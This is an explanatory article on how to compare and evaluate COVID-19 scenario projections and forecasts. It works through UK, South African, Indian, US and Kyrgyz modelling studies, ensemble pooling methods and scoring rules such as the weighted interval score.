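Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2021) screened 386 models for *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* and could use only seven. The others covered fewer than five countries, projected less than four weeks ahead, did not project deaths, or lacked downloadable results with dated earlier versions. The team compared deaths because the number of confirmed cases depends heavily on testing. Since the modellers had used different death counts, the team also shifted each curve to match the recorded total on the day the projection was released.

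Errors were grouped by region, release month and number of weeks ahead. Among models released in October 2020, the median error in cumulative deaths rose from 1.0% at one week to 26.9% at twelve weeks. A poor model could therefore look more accurate than a good one if it was judged at two weeks and the good one at ten.

The rules were harder to match. When a modelling group had published several scenarios, Friedman and colleagues took the baseline as its best estimate of what would happen. But Imperial College's baseline assumed that current movement and interventions would continue, which is a condition and not necessarily what the modellers expected. (Members of the team behind one of the seven models carried out this comparison.)

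### When a forecast and a scenario projection differ

A forecast and a scenario projection can differ even if they come from the same model. Suppose a forecaster in the example country thinks there is a 70% chance that the government will impose the partial lockdown tomorrow and a 30% chance that it will add no restrictions. The projections for the next 30 days are 83,000 infections with the partial lockdown and 880,000 with no added restrictions. The forecast is the probability-weighted average, 0.7 × 83,000 + 0.3 × 880,000, or about 322,000 infections, which is far from either projection.

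If the government imposes the lockdown and 83,000 people catch the virus, that would not refute either the forecast, in which this outcome had a 70% chance, or the projection of 880,000, which was for no change in the rules. A fair comparison for a scenario projection is another projection under the same rules, or a forecaster's estimate of what would happen under them.

The distinction between projections and forecasts hardly matters in periods when the rules change little. From August 2020, British modellers produced official projections for the next four to six weeks, assuming that nothing would change except immunity and known events such as school terms. Manley, Bayley and colleagues (2024) write in *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections* that these "were not planned to be forecasts", but still score the projections against events from November 2021 to December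 2022. This is reasonable because England had no legal restrictions for most of that time, so few rule changes could have made the projections inaccurate.

### 510,000 deaths or 350,000

In early 2020, Imperial's Report 9 projected 510,000 deaths in an unmitigated epidemic, while LSHTM's model projected 350,000. These figures seem far apart. The two projections have similar conditions, since neither includes extra deaths from overcrowded hospitals, but they match less closely in the places they cover and the quantities they report.

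| | Imperial, Great Britain | LSHTM, UK |
|---|---|---|
| Population | About 64.5 million | 66.4 million |
| R0 | 2.4 | 2.7 on average |
| Share infected | 81% | 85% (57–95%) |
| Infections | About 52 million | About 56 million |
| Deaths per infection | 0.9% (0.4–1.4%) | 0.63% (0.45–0.79%) |
| Deaths | 510,000 | 350,000 (170,000–480,000) |

LSHTM's headline figure was 23 million "clinical cases", which looks like less than half of Imperial's infections. But Davies and colleagues counted only people with clear symptoms, and in their model these were 42% of everyone infected. Applying the 85% to 66.4 million people gives about 56 million infections. (Dividing 23 million by 0.42 gives 55 million, because the published figures are medians from many runs and don't multiply exactly.)

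Fatality rates are also easy to compare wrongly. The LSHTM figure to compare with Imperial's 0.9% is 0.63%. LSHTM also published a rate of 1.5%, but that is the share of clinical cases who die.

The two models therefore project similar numbers of infections but different fatality rates. If 0.9% of LSHTM's 56.4 million infections were fatal, there would be about 508,000 deaths, almost exactly Imperial's figure. The match is partly coincidental, because 0.9% of Imperial's own 52 million infections is only 470,000, and its total implies a rate closer to 0.98%. Still, the fatality rate clearly explains the gap in deaths. The difference in R0 works in the opposite direction, since Imperial's model gave 550,000 deaths when R0 was 2.6.

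Both fatality rates came from Chinese data. Ferguson and colleagues used an analysis that estimated deaths among all infected people, including those testing had missed, and adjusted its estimates to the British population. Their fatality rate for people aged 80 and over was 9.3% of infections. Davies and colleagues used 7.7% for the same age group but applied it only to clinical cases, so their rate per infection was lower still.

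The forecasts look closer when their ranges are compared. Imperial gave no interval for deaths, but scaling its central estimate of 510,000 by its range for the fatality rate gives roughly 230,000 to 790,000. That range includes LSHTM's estimate of 350,000, though Imperial's central estimate is just above LSHTM's upper limit of 480,000. The two ranges measure different uncertainties, because the scaled one covers only the fatality rate, while LSHTM's comes from runs with different values of R0 and different shares of people with symptoms.

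### How many infections did South Africa miss?

The British projections differed in an input that readers could look up, but projected infections in South Africa depended on a testing assumption that is much easier to overlook.

Gu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19 PREDICTION IN SOUTH AFRICA*, fitted three models to reported cases up to 31 December 2020. One of them, SAPHIRE, separates detected and undetected infections. The team projected total infections among the country's roughly 58 million people by 28 February 2021, assuming that the trend from one of its earlier lockdown levels continued. The total was 29.3 million under the strict-lockdown trend, 36.9–37.8 million under the intermediate levels and 43.3 million under the least strict.

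These totals assumed that testing had found 10% of infections at the start, in March 2020. Raising this share to 25% reduced the projection under the least strict trend from 43.3 million to 10.6 million. The assumption about testing made more than twice as much difference as the choice between the strictest and least strict trends.

The paper uses r0 for the initial ascertainment rate, the share of infections that testing detected. This is easy to mistake for R0, the basic reproduction number. Reading an r0 of 0.25 as R0 would wrongly imply that the epidemic died out almost immediately.

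The share matters so much because reported cases equal infections multiplied by the fraction detected. SAPHIRE lets both transmission and detection change from one lockdown level to the next, so very different combinations of the two can fit the same reported cases. With an initial share of 10%, the model estimates that testing found 1.7% of infections from June to mid-August 2020. With 25%, it estimates about 95% for the same months, which is hard to believe when a very high proportion of tests were positive. Both versions fitted reported cases up to December with the same average error, 3.2%.

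A good fit to reported cases is weak evidence that a projection has total infections right, but antibody surveys provide another check. Among blood donors tested in four provinces in mid-January 2021, the share with antibodies ranged from 32% in the Northern Cape to 63% in the Eastern Cape. The projections of 43.3 million and 10.6 million infections equal 75% and 18% of the population, both outside that range. Some results are too low even compared with reported cases. With an initial share of 25%, the trend from the second-loosest level gave only 0.9 million infections by the end of February, but the country had already reported about that many cases before the projection began.

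The team's own model, eSEIRD, gave similar projections of 41.2 million infections with an initial share of 10% and 41.6 million with 25%. It started from the assumption that testing found around 10% of infections in every period, whereas SAPHIRE assumed this only for the first. Gu and colleagues suspect that eSEIRD's stability is an artefact of its statistical structure. eSEIRD was also less accurate, predicting about 0.92 million reported cases by the end of January, when 1.38 million were recorded.

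The two models' totals, 43.3 and 41.2 million, are similar but are based on different restrictions. The SAPHIRE projection continues the least strict trend, while the eSEIRD projection reduces transmission by a quarter from January because South Africa had just tightened its restrictions.

### Five models for India

In *A comparison of five epidemiological models for transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in India*, Purkayastha, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2021) avoided most matching problems by running all five models themselves. They used data up to 15 October 2020 and assumed that the rules and people's behaviour would stay the same afterwards.

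The baseline model extends the curve of reported cases. eSIR is an SIR model with a changing transmission rate. SAPHIRE and SEIR-fansy also model undetected infections. The fifth model, Imperial College's ICM, estimates infections from deaths. The table gives cumulative totals in millions, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Reported cases by 31 October | Reported cases by 31 December | All infections by 31 October |
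|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.71 (8.63–8.80) | 13.34 (12.81–13.93) | – |
| eSIR | 8.35 (7.19–9.60) | 14.85 (9.88–21.81) | – |
| SAPHIRE | 8.17 (7.90–8.52) | 9.26 (8.19–10.35) | 578 (46–1,134) |
| SEIR-fansy | 8.51 (8.18–8.85) | 10.97 (10.57–11.40) | 59 (57–62) |
| ICM | – | – | 37 (25–59) |
| Recorded | 8.18 | 10.29 | Unknown |

The four projections of reported cases for October are within 7% of each other, but the highest projection of total infections is almost 16 times the lowest. SAPHIRE is the most accurate for reported cases in October, yet its central estimate puts the infected share of India's population at 43%, compared with 3% in ICM.

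Cumulative totals also make models look more accurate than they are, because most of the cases had already happened when the projection began. India reported 2.11 million new cases in November and December. Subtracting each model's October total from its December total gives the new cases it projected: 2.46 million for SEIR-fansy, 1.09 million for SAPHIRE, 4.63 million for the baseline and 6.50 million for eSIR. SAPHIRE's December total is 10% too low, but it projected about half the new cases that India reported.

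The intervals give a different ranking from the central values. The baseline's narrow intervals miss the recorded figure on both dates. The eSIR intervals contain it both times, but the December one is too wide to be much use to a hospital planner. The three models don't strictly contradict each other on total infections, but only because SAPHIRE's interval, from 3% to 85% of the population, is wide enough to overlap the other two.

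The modellers fixed most of SEIR-fansy's inputs when calculating its much narrower interval for infections, 57 to 62 million. When they varied those inputs, the model's estimates of undetected infections changed substantially.

The SAPHIRE model's estimates depended on the assumed share of infections detected at the start. When Purkayastha and colleagues raised this share from 7% to 14%, the estimated number of infections per reported case fell from 117 to 0.07. The second figure is impossible because it means fewer infections than reported cases. The researchers used 10% because it gave the best fit.

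ICM avoids this problem by using deaths, but its result depends on the fatality rate. The paper gives that rate as 0.1%, which is hard to reconcile with its total of 37 million infections. At 0.1%, the roughly 122,000 deaths India had recorded by the end of October would require more than 120 million infections. A rate of 0.3–0.4% fits the published total better, and the team also tried 0.4%. They found that all the values they tried fitted the data about equally well but gave different totals for infections.

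### Pooling several projections

Modellers often combine several models instead of choosing one. The simplest way is to average the central values, but an outlier can distort the average. The three Indian estimates of total infections average 225 million, which is far from all three, while their median is 59 million.

Most modern pooling combines whole probability distributions. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, compare the two main methods. Let F_i(x) be the probability, according to model i, that the outcome is at most x, and let w_i be the weight given to that model, with the weights adding up to 1. The linear opinion pool averages the probabilities at each value:

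$$F_{\text{pool}}(x) = \sum_i w_i F_i(x)$$

The Vincent average instead takes the value that each model gives for a fixed probability θ, such as its median or its 95th percentile, and averages those values:

$$F_{\text{Vincent}}^{-1}(\theta) = \sum_i w_i F_i^{-1}(\theta)$$

Both methods give the same mean, but the linear pool is usually wider and never narrower. Its variance is the average variance within the models plus the variance between their means:

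$$\sigma^2_{\text{pool}} = \sum_i w_i \sigma_i^2 + \sum_i w_i (\mu_i - \mu_{\text{pool}})^2$$

In one example, two models predict the number of cases with normal distributions. The first has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the second has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 5. With equal weights, the linear pool and the Vincent average both have a mean of 110. The linear pool has a standard deviation of 12.7 and two peaks, near 100 and 120, while the Vincent average is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 7.5. If a clinic can handle 125 cases, the chance that it will be overwhelmed is 8% under the linear pool and about 2% under the Vincent average.

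The better method depends on why the models disagree. If they are all slightly inaccurate estimates of the same thing, the differences are noise, and it makes sense to cancel them with a Vincent average. If the models represent different possibilities, averaging their values can produce an outcome that is unlikely under every model. The forecaster in the example country had this problem, because the epidemic would follow either the partial-lockdown curve or the other one, and a forecast centred halfway between them would match neither curve.

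Howerton and colleagues compared two ways of combining projections, the linear pool and the Vincent average, using four simulated models of an outbreak among 1,000 people. Two models assumed that immunity fades and two that it lasts. For cumulative cases over a year, the linear pool scored better in 84% of the simulated outcomes, because the Vincent average gave the most probability to totals between those expected with fading immunity and those expected with lasting immunity. For the height of the epidemic's peak, which comes before immunity has time to fade, the Vincent average scored better in 54% of outcomes.

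A linear pool can be too wide when one model is an outlier. Trimming narrows it by dropping the highest and lowest probabilities at each value before averaging the rest. Howerton and colleagues tried trimmed and untrimmed linear pools, and a Vincent average that used medians, for the US scenario hub. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple linear pools tend to give intervals that are too wide for short-term forecasts. For longer-term COVID-19 projections, the trimmed pool did best because the individual models were overconfident. The paper also reports that a pool needs at least three models and that each extra one adds less.

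England's medium-term projections combined at least three models in a linear pool with equal weights. Manley and colleagues found that the combined projection followed the data more closely than the individual models did while the epidemic was growing or shrinking.

Modellers disagree about whether equal weights are justified. Before the pandemic, den Boon and colleagues discouraged them and advised against pooling uncertainty ranges, since each team's range may include different things. They would combine results only if every model supported the same policy. Later evidence from forecasting favours equal weights, which often perform about as well as more complex schemes. For scenario projections, modellers can rarely calculate better weights because the assumed conditions may never occur. Pooling seems reasonable when the teams have matched their scenarios and also publish their separate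 results. For India's total infections, the separate results are more useful than any average.

### When agreement means little

If ten models agree, it is tempting to treat them as ten pieces of evidence. But den Boon and colleagues note that even models that count as independent may share components, assumptions and data, and that teams who compare results may drift towards each other. Suppose the models are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ. Then N models are worth only

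$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten models are worth 1.8, and adding more can never raise this above 2.

Imperial and LSHTM projected that similar shares of the population would be infected, 81% and 85%. Both teams took R0 from early outbreaks and assumed that behaviour would not change and that nobody would catch the virus twice. With those assumptions, the final-size equation alone gives 88% infected for an R0 of 2.4 and 92% for 2.7. The agreement between the two models therefore confirms the arithmetic, but is very weak evidence that four-fifths of the population would have caught the virus.

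Models can also leave out the same factor. In the autumn of 2020, many of the models that Friedman and colleagues compared did not explicitly include seasonality. These models tended to project flat or falling deaths for the northern winter, while those that included it projected large increases. Deaths then rose sharply in much of the northern hemisphere. The Omicron projections for England similarly left out voluntary caution.

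Pooling forecasts cannot correct an error that all the models share. If every model treats immunity as lasting when it actually fades, both the linear pool and the Vincent average will be centred on the wrong value, and close agreement between the models will make the combined intervals too narrow.

Agreement between estimates is stronger evidence when they have different sources of error. A survey of antibodies in donated blood can be wrong if donors differ from the general population, and a model fitted to reported cases can be wrong if testing changes. If both had given the same share of South Africans infected, that would have been better evidence than agreement from two more models fitted to the same case counts.

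## Checking scenario projections against what happened

Comparing a forecast with the outcome measures its accuracy. The same comparison can mislead for a scenario projection, because governments rarely keep exactly to the rules the scenario assumed. Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, split the gap between projection and outcome into two parts. Scenario deviation is the difference between the assumed and actual conditions. Model miscalibration is the error the model would have made even if those conditions had matched.

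### Two sources of error

Suppose a modeller projects 100,000 infections in a region over two months if the existing rules stay in force. After three weeks the government tightens the rules, and only 70,000 people catch the virus. That is 30,000 fewer than projected, but the projection assumed the rules wouldn't change. Researchers then study similar regions that kept the old rules, and estimate that this region would have had 120,000 infections if it had kept them too. By that estimate, the projection was 20,000 too low for the conditions it assumed.

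Let P(x) be the projection under the assumed conditions x, Y(x) the outcome that those conditions would have produced, and Y(x*) the outcome under the conditions that occurred. Then

$$\underbrace{P(x) - Y(x^*)}_{\text{observed gap}} = \underbrace{P(x) - Y(x)}_{\text{model error}} + \underbrace{Y(x) - Y(x^*)}_{\text{scenario error}}$$

In the example, 30,000 = −20,000 + 50,000. Someone who saw only the projection and the outcome would conclude that the model's projections are too high and adjust the next one down, when it should be adjusted up.

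The two errors can also cancel each other out. If the government had tightened the rules less and 100,000 people had caught the virus, the projection would have matched the outcome exactly, despite the same model error of −20,000. Howerton and Lessler therefore define a "total error" that adds the absolute values of the two errors. It is 70,000 in the first case and 40,000 in the second.

They argue that model error matters most, because ministers choose between the scenarios as the modellers specified them. But calculating model error requires Y(x), the outcome that would have occurred under scenario x, which nobody observes. Rerunning the model under the rules that actually applied gives its error under those rules only. A model that underestimates the effect of every restriction could be accurate under those rules and wrong under both stricter and looser ones.

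Some assumptions are the same in every scenario, and an evaluator has to decide whether errors in them count as scenario deviation or miscalibration. Howerton and Lessler accept either choice but recommend making it when designing the scenarios, so that nobody can later pick the one that makes the model look better. The dispute over England's Omicron projections, which left out voluntary caution, is partly about this choice. If the omission was a condition of the scenarios, the projections were too high largely because of scenario deviation, but if the model was meant to predict behaviour, the same gap is miscalibration.

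### Three ways to estimate model error

The first method is to score only the scenarios that turned out to be close to reality, and to treat any remaining difference in conditions as unimportant. It is simple, but the evaluator has to decide how close a scenario must be. With a loose standard, scenario deviation still affects the scores, but a strict one may exclude every scenario.

The other two methods need projections for many places where conditions varied, such as American states with different vaccine uptake. In the second method, each team reruns its model with the uptake that each state actually reached and calculates the error. A statistical curve relating error to uptake then estimates the error at the uptake each scenario assumed. The teams have to rerun their models without using what they have learned since the original projections.

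In the third method, researchers fit a curve to the states' actual outcomes and use it to estimate what would have happened at the level of uptake each scenario assumed. They then compare the models' projections with those estimates. Any bias in the curve affects every model equally, so it is less likely to change their ranking.

Howerton and Lessler tested the methods on simulated outbreaks in 50 places, where they knew the outcome under any conditions. Each place had an R0 between 2 and 3 and vaccine coverage between 30% and 50%. Ten slightly inaccurate models projected the size of each outbreak at exactly 30% and 50% coverage.

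The first method gave systematically wrong answers, even though no place was more than ten percentage points from the nearer scenario. Real coverage was always above 30%, so outbreaks were smaller than they would have been in the low scenario, and the projections for that scenario looked too high. Projections for the high scenario looked too low for the opposite reason. The other methods did better. In a statistical test, the estimated and true errors did not differ significantly in 14 of 20 combinations of model and scenario for the second method, and in 10 of 20 for the third. The third method was less accurate at low coverage in places with a high R0, where a simple curve did not fully capture the effect of herd immunity.

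Despite this result, Howerton and Lessler prefer the third method in most cases, because researchers already have well-tested tools for estimating what would have happened under other conditions. They recommend the second method where a simple curve cannot describe the epidemic, and ideally using both methods.

The test was easy for both methods. The models had nearly the right structure, the data were perfect, and the researchers could use each place's true R0. Vaccine coverage also varied independently of everything else, whereas governments tighten lockdowns where infections are rising, so places with strict rules differ from places with loose ones in other ways. Coverage is also a single measurable number, but two countries with a "partial lockdown" may have closed different things.

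### Scoring a range

Most projections give a range as well as a central value, so a score has to assess both. The simplest measure is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated interval. If a team's 95% intervals contain only 60% of outcomes, they are too narrow or in the wrong place. But coverage ignores width, so an interval from zero to the entire population would have perfect coverage even though it is useless.

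The weighted interval score also penalises width. Let o be the outcome and m the projected median. For each of K intervals, w is the width from its lower to its upper end, α is the probability that the projection leaves outside it (0.05 for a 95% interval), and d is the distance by which the outcome misses it, or zero if the outcome falls inside. The score is

$$\text{WIS} = \frac{|o - m| + \sum_{k} \left(\alpha_k w_k + 2 d_k\right)}{2K + 1}$$

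Lower scores are better. Here are the scores for two projections with a median of 100 and a single interval each:

| 95% interval | Score if the outcome is 110 | Score if the outcome is 130 |
|---|---|---|
| 80–120 | 4.0 | 17.3 |
| 50–150 | 5.0 | 11.7 |

A narrow interval scores better than a wide one if it contains the outcome, but much worse if it does not. The score is in the same units as the count being projected, so errors in California usually affect the average score more than errors in Vermont. Evaluators therefore often divide one model's average score by another's for the same weeks and places. A ratio below 1 means the first model did better.

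### The US Scenario Modeling Hub

The largest check of this kind covers the American hub that pooled projections from several teams. The hub publicly released 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022, each with four scenarios. After the first round, the scenarios usually combined two values for each of two uncertain quantities, such as high or low vaccine uptake and a more or less transmissible variant. The organisers tried to pick one value above the true one and one below it. Howerton and colleagues later found data on 19 of the 28 quantities, and the true value fell between the two chosen values for 14 of those 19.

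New variants caused more error in the scenarios than badly chosen values did. The scenarios stayed close to reality for an average of 22 weeks (median 16) before an unanticipated variant invalidated their assumptions, which happened in 7 of the 14 rounds. The hub withheld another round because Omicron arrived before the round's release.

The evaluators used the first of the three methods to separate model error from scenario deviation. They dropped the weeks after an unexpected variant had become dominant, then kept the scenarios closest to the recorded vaccine uptake and the later estimates of each variant's properties. This left 31% of the scenario-week combinations. A later simulation study, also led by Howerton, found this method biased, so the evaluation's scores probably still reflect some scenario deviation.

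On this selection, the hub's pooled 95% intervals for weekly cases contained 79% of outcomes, compared with a median of 40% for single models. The results for hospital admissions and deaths were almost the same. Single teams were badly overconfident, and pooling corrected much of this but not all. The pooled projections ranked in the top three for 39 of 42 combinations of round and outcome, but first in only 19.

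The evaluators also compared the pool with two simpler benchmarks. The first assumed that cases would stay at their current level. The pool's average score was 46% better, but this varied widely, and in its worst round the pool scored more than three times as badly as the no-change assumption. The second was the pooled forecast that a sister project had made four weeks before each date. The scenario projections did worse than this forecast, with a score for cases 1.48 times as high (higher is worse). The forecasters had the advantage of using data from four weeks earlier, while some projections were many months old. But the projections also had an advantage, because the evaluators chose the best-matching scenarios after the event.

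The hub was weakest at warning of new waves. The evaluators classed cases as rising if they had grown by more than about 14% in two weeks, with similar thresholds for admissions and deaths. The pool's median identified only 24% of the increases that occurred. It projected a level trend for about half of them and a decrease for 23%. Pooling is one likely reason, because when several models project a peak in different weeks, their combined median can be flat. Planning for the upper end of the range would have caught 46% of the increases but produced more false alarms.

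Two rounds of projections in 2021 missed the timing and size of the Delta wave and scored worst of all, although their assumptions about Delta's transmissibility were consistent with most later estimates. Howerton and colleagues suggest that this was because vaccine protection faded unexpectedly fast and people became less careful during the early-summer lull. The two Omicron rounds scored best and beat the four-week forecasts for cases and admissions. Data from South Africa had helped with the assumptions, and the variant evaded immunity so widely that differences between places mattered less.

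In 18 of the 42 combinations, the scenarios closest to reality did not score best, which suggests that the pool's projections were sometimes accurate even though the assumptions behind them were wrong.

The evaluation did not test the assumptions about NPIs, which matter most for comparing levels of restrictions. The early rounds included scenarios with stronger or weaker NPIs, but Howerton and colleagues could find no data on compliance and effectiveness detailed enough to show which scenario had come closest to reality. They had records of official policies and of people's movements, but neither matched what the scenarios specified, so they treated all the NPI assumptions as equally realistic. The good scores for pooling show that combining several models gave more reliable ranges for cases, but not that the hub correctly estimated how many more infections weaker rules would cause.

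### England's roadmap out of lockdown

England's 2021 plan for lifting restrictions allows a more direct check, because the government published the steps and mostly kept to them. The University of Warwick team produced six sets of projections between February and October and later reviewed its own work. *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data* finds that hospital admissions up to September 2021 generally stayed within the projections' 95% intervals.

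The first projection, from 6 February, contained four substantial errors. The team overestimated how much people would mix after the final step and underestimated how well vaccines would protect them, which made the projection too high. The team also assumed a faster vaccination campaign than took place and could not have included the Delta variant, which made the projection too low. The medians for the scenarios closest to the actual timetable still gave roughly the right scale of hospital admissions.

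The second projection had similar offsetting errors. Delta raised the reproduction number by an estimated 67%. If people also mixed 40% less than a modeller had assumed, the two errors would cancel almost exactly (1.67 × 0.6 ≈ 1.0). The curve would fit well but poorly predict the effect of a further relaxation.

In May the errors did not cancel out. The third projection again assumed too much mixing, but its median for admissions stayed roughly level until the final step, while actual admissions rose. Delta was the main reason for the gap, though the team had also expected a reproduction number near 1, where small errors matter most.

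The fourth projection, on 8 June, was too high. The team had very little data on how well vaccines worked against Delta, and its central assumption was that one dose prevented 34% of infections. It also expected people to go back to mixing freely. The run with its most optimistic vaccine assumptions came much closer to what happened. Ministers were then deciding whether to remove the last legal limits on 21 June, and they waited until 19 July.

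Predicting behaviour was the most persistent difficulty. In the first four projections, the team assumed that people would change their habits at once when a rule ended. The data later showed that people reacted quickly to new restrictions but only slowly to their removal. Two sudden changes then made the fifth projection less accurate. Mixing increased during the European football championship, and in July a surge of alerts from the contact-tracing app sent large numbers of people into isolation. None of the seven patterns of behaviour the team had modelled included either event.

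The review is a weaker test than the American one. The team compared curves by eye and chose not to make a formal statistical comparison, arguing that no projection could allow for every unknown. They did not publish a weighted interval score, so their comparison does not penalise projections for having wide ranges. The range for July 2021, for instance, combined the 95% intervals of all seven behaviour patterns. Most of the later data fell inside it, but data can easily fall inside a range that wide.

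Ministers had asked whether each step would overwhelm hospitals, and the roadmap projections look better when judged on that question. Except in June, the projections generally indicated that admissions would stay well below the peaks of the first two waves, and admissions did stay well below them until Omicron arrived.

### Five ways out of lockdown in Kyrgyzstan

In April 2020, a group of Kyrgyz modellers used an age-structured model to project what would happen if the country ended its first lockdown on 10 May or extended it. Their five scenarios ranged from full release to a much longer lockdown followed by continued distancing. The government ended the lockdown on 10 May. It kept schools closed until the end of the month and kept a partial travel ban and contact tracing, but the tracing soon broke down. These conditions were close to the full-release scenario. *Mathematical Modelling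 Projections Versus the Actual Course of the COVID-19 Epidemic* (Moldokmatova, Dooronbekova and colleagues, 2023) compared that scenario with official figures.

| | Projected, full release | Official figures |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | End of June to mid-July | Mid-July |
| Reported cases a day at the peak | 14,000 | About a tenth of that |
| Hospital care | About 20,000 general beds needed a day | 19,774 patients on 18 July |
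| Deaths | 6,300 by the end of the simulation | 1,362 in June and July |

The projected timing was off by about two weeks, which is good for a model fitted by eye to 729 cases and eight deaths. The size of the wave is much harder to judge. The projection was for 14,000 reported cases and another 180,000 unreported infections a day, which assumes that testing would find about 7% of infections. If testing found only 0.7%, the projected number of reported cases would have been ten times too high even if the projected number of infections was right.

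We have good reasons to doubt the official figures. Until 17 July they counted only people with a positive PCR test and left out patients diagnosed with COVID-19 pneumonia. In the first 17 days of July, 610 people died of pneumonia, almost as many as in the whole of 2019. The number of hospital patients also came close to the projected need for general beds, although Moldokmatova and colleagues say that, overall, projected hospital demand was higher than reported. The projected deaths cover a longer period than the official ones.

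However, Kyrgyzstan's second wave in October and November suggests that the projected wave really was too large. In the model, 83% of the population caught the virus and stayed immune. With a reproduction number of about 2.1 after the lockdown, that would leave Rt at roughly 0.36, so transmission would have to almost triple before infections could grow again. The team blames the second wave on protests and mass gatherings after a disputed election. These may well have contributed, but they could hardly have started a large wave if five in six people had been immune.

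The paper concludes that the model captured the size of the peak as well as its timing. The data support only the second claim.

Kyrgyz data can also test only one of the five scenarios. The modellers had advised that extending the lockdown by four weeks with no measures afterwards would barely reduce the share of people infected, from 82.7% to 82.4%, while ending it on time but keeping up strong distancing and isolation would lower the peak by 70%. These comparisons were the useful part of the advice, but nobody can check them because Kyrgyzstan took neither course.

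### A lockdown one week earlier

The best-known claim about an untried policy in Britain comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report of November 2025. *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* states that if a mandatory lockdown had begun on or immediately after 16 March 2020, instead of on 23 March, England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths by 1 July, a reduction of 48%.

The estimate that an earlier lockdown could have saved 23,000 lives came from modelling by Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London, according to Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. No later observation can confirm it, or the similar estimate by Knock and colleagues, because England locked down only once in March 2020. A model can closely reproduce the recorded deaths and still be wrong about how many people would have died under an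 earlier lockdown.

A rough calculation shows what the estimate depends on. If infections double every T days before a lockdown, and the same lockdown begins a week earlier, the wave shrinks by about

$$1 - 2^{-7/T}$$

A 48% reduction corresponds to a doubling time of 7.4 days. If infections were still doubling every 3.5 days that week, the reduction would be 75%, and with a doubling time of 14 days it would be 29%. The size of the reduction therefore depends on how much the advice of 16 March had already slowed the epidemic. Wood's reconstruction, in which fatal infections were probably falling before the lockdown took effect, implies a smaller reduction than the Inquiry's figure.

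UnHerd (2025) called the estimate "simply not credible", citing a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average. That average covers places with different rules and starting dates, so it is weak evidence about a single week of rapid growth in England. Still, if people would have cut their contacts almost as much without a legal order, issuing it earlier would have saved far fewer lives than estimated.

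Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, whose analysis Johnston reports, object that the Inquiry presented speculative modelling as settled fact. They have a point about the wording. The full report, as quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2025), says that "modelling has established" the reduction. Hallett, in *Module 2 Report*, the statement given on publication, says only that "the evidence suggests" it, which is fairer. BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* went further than either and presented a modelled estimate as a count, reporting that the delay "led to 23,000 more deaths".

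The UK Covid-19 Inquiry was more cautious about its other alternatives and gave no numbers for them. Hallett writes that the lockdown might have been shorter, and "conceivably" unnecessary, if the advice of 16 March had come sooner. The Inquiry also concludes that a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in late September or early October 2020 could have shortened or even prevented England's November lockdown.

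The autumn allows at least some comparison between the four nations. Northern Ireland let its restrictions lapse for a week, and Hallett links the lapse to a 25% rise in cases. Even this is hard to interpret, because cases lag behind infections, so some people who tested positive that week would have caught the virus while the restrictions were still in force.
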